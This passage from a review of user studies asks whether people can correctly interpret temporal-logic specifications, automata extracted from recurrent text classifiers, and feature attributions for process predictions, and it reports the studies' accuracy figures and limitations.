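### Checking what a formula allows

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) set a harder task and included people with no training. They used signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits. Their 62 participants looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid and decided whether every plan that satisfied a specification would win. Participants could answer "yes", "no, because some of the plans lose" or "no, because no plan satisfies it".

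On average, people were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored about 50 per cent.

People were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, and both effects were large (0.82 and −1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Participants more familiar with formal methods did slightly better (rank correlation 0.28), but the 13 most familiar were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

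Translating the formulas into ordinary language or presenting them as decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the text. The researchers also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal specifications as interpretable, and found that none had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

These results don't show that people would misread Lequen's "every spanner is eventually carried". The specifications in the experiment had 17 to 49 symbols, and checking one trace is easier than considering every possible plan. But reading a formula to find out whether a classifier ever accepts an agent that opens a door without a key is much the same task as the participants had. A program can do this more reliably by running two automata side by side, so that the person only has to read the example it finds.

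Practice might also help. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser game in which players cast spells by making temporal formulas true, but its cards don't currently use "until", one of the operators people most need to practise.

### The nearest tests of automata and attributions

No published experiment seems to have given people an automaton or attributions from a recurrent classifier of agents' actions and measured what they could do with them. Researchers have judged newer methods for event traces mainly by other standards, which an explanation can meet while still confusing its reader. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, 2026) measured how stable and concise the explanations were. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) used recorded event logs to test a method that finds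 which events make a trace satisfy or violate a formula.

The closest user study of an extracted automaton involved text classifiers. In *DeepSeer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained networks with gated recurrent units to classify news articles by topic and to detect insincere questions on a website. They clustered each network's hidden states into a 40-state machine and labelled each state with the words that often led to it. The 28 participants were all graduate students. Half used this tool, and half used LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input to score each word.

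Participants had ten minutes to explain five of the network's errors. The DeepSeer group gave an average of 4.3 reasonable explanations and the LIME group 1.9 (p < 0.0001). The LIME group also blamed more wrong words, 3.5 per person compared with 0.9. One DeepSeer user noticed that "football" had sent the network to a sports state, but that "UK" then moved it to a world-news state, where it got stuck. A list of word scores can't show this sequence. But the DeepSeer group found the work more mentally demanding.

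It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the automaton. DeepSeer also showed the network's prediction after every word, and all 14 users found this helpful, while 11 found the state diagram helpful. Two of the researchers decided what counted as a correct explanation by inspecting the hidden states and the training data, which may have favoured a tool that displays hidden states. The automaton for news articles also gave a different prediction from its network on about 15 per cent of test articles, while the network was wrong on only 12 per cent, so the automaton could have been unreliable on the errors that people were trying to explain.

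For attributions, the closest evidence comes from business processes, such as the handling of a claim. In *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022) gave process analysts predictions about unfinished event traces, with plots of how much each feature contributed. The plots included LIME and Shapley-based scores, which are related to TimeSHAP's. Participants could generally understand the plots and use them to make decisions. People with machine-learning experience understood them more easily but were more reluctant to act on them, because the plots mainly showed correlations, not causes.

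Their caution seems justified, because an attribution can show what influenced a classifier's output but not what would change the outcome of the process. The participants without machine-learning experience, who found it easier to base decisions on the plots, may have been less aware of this difference.
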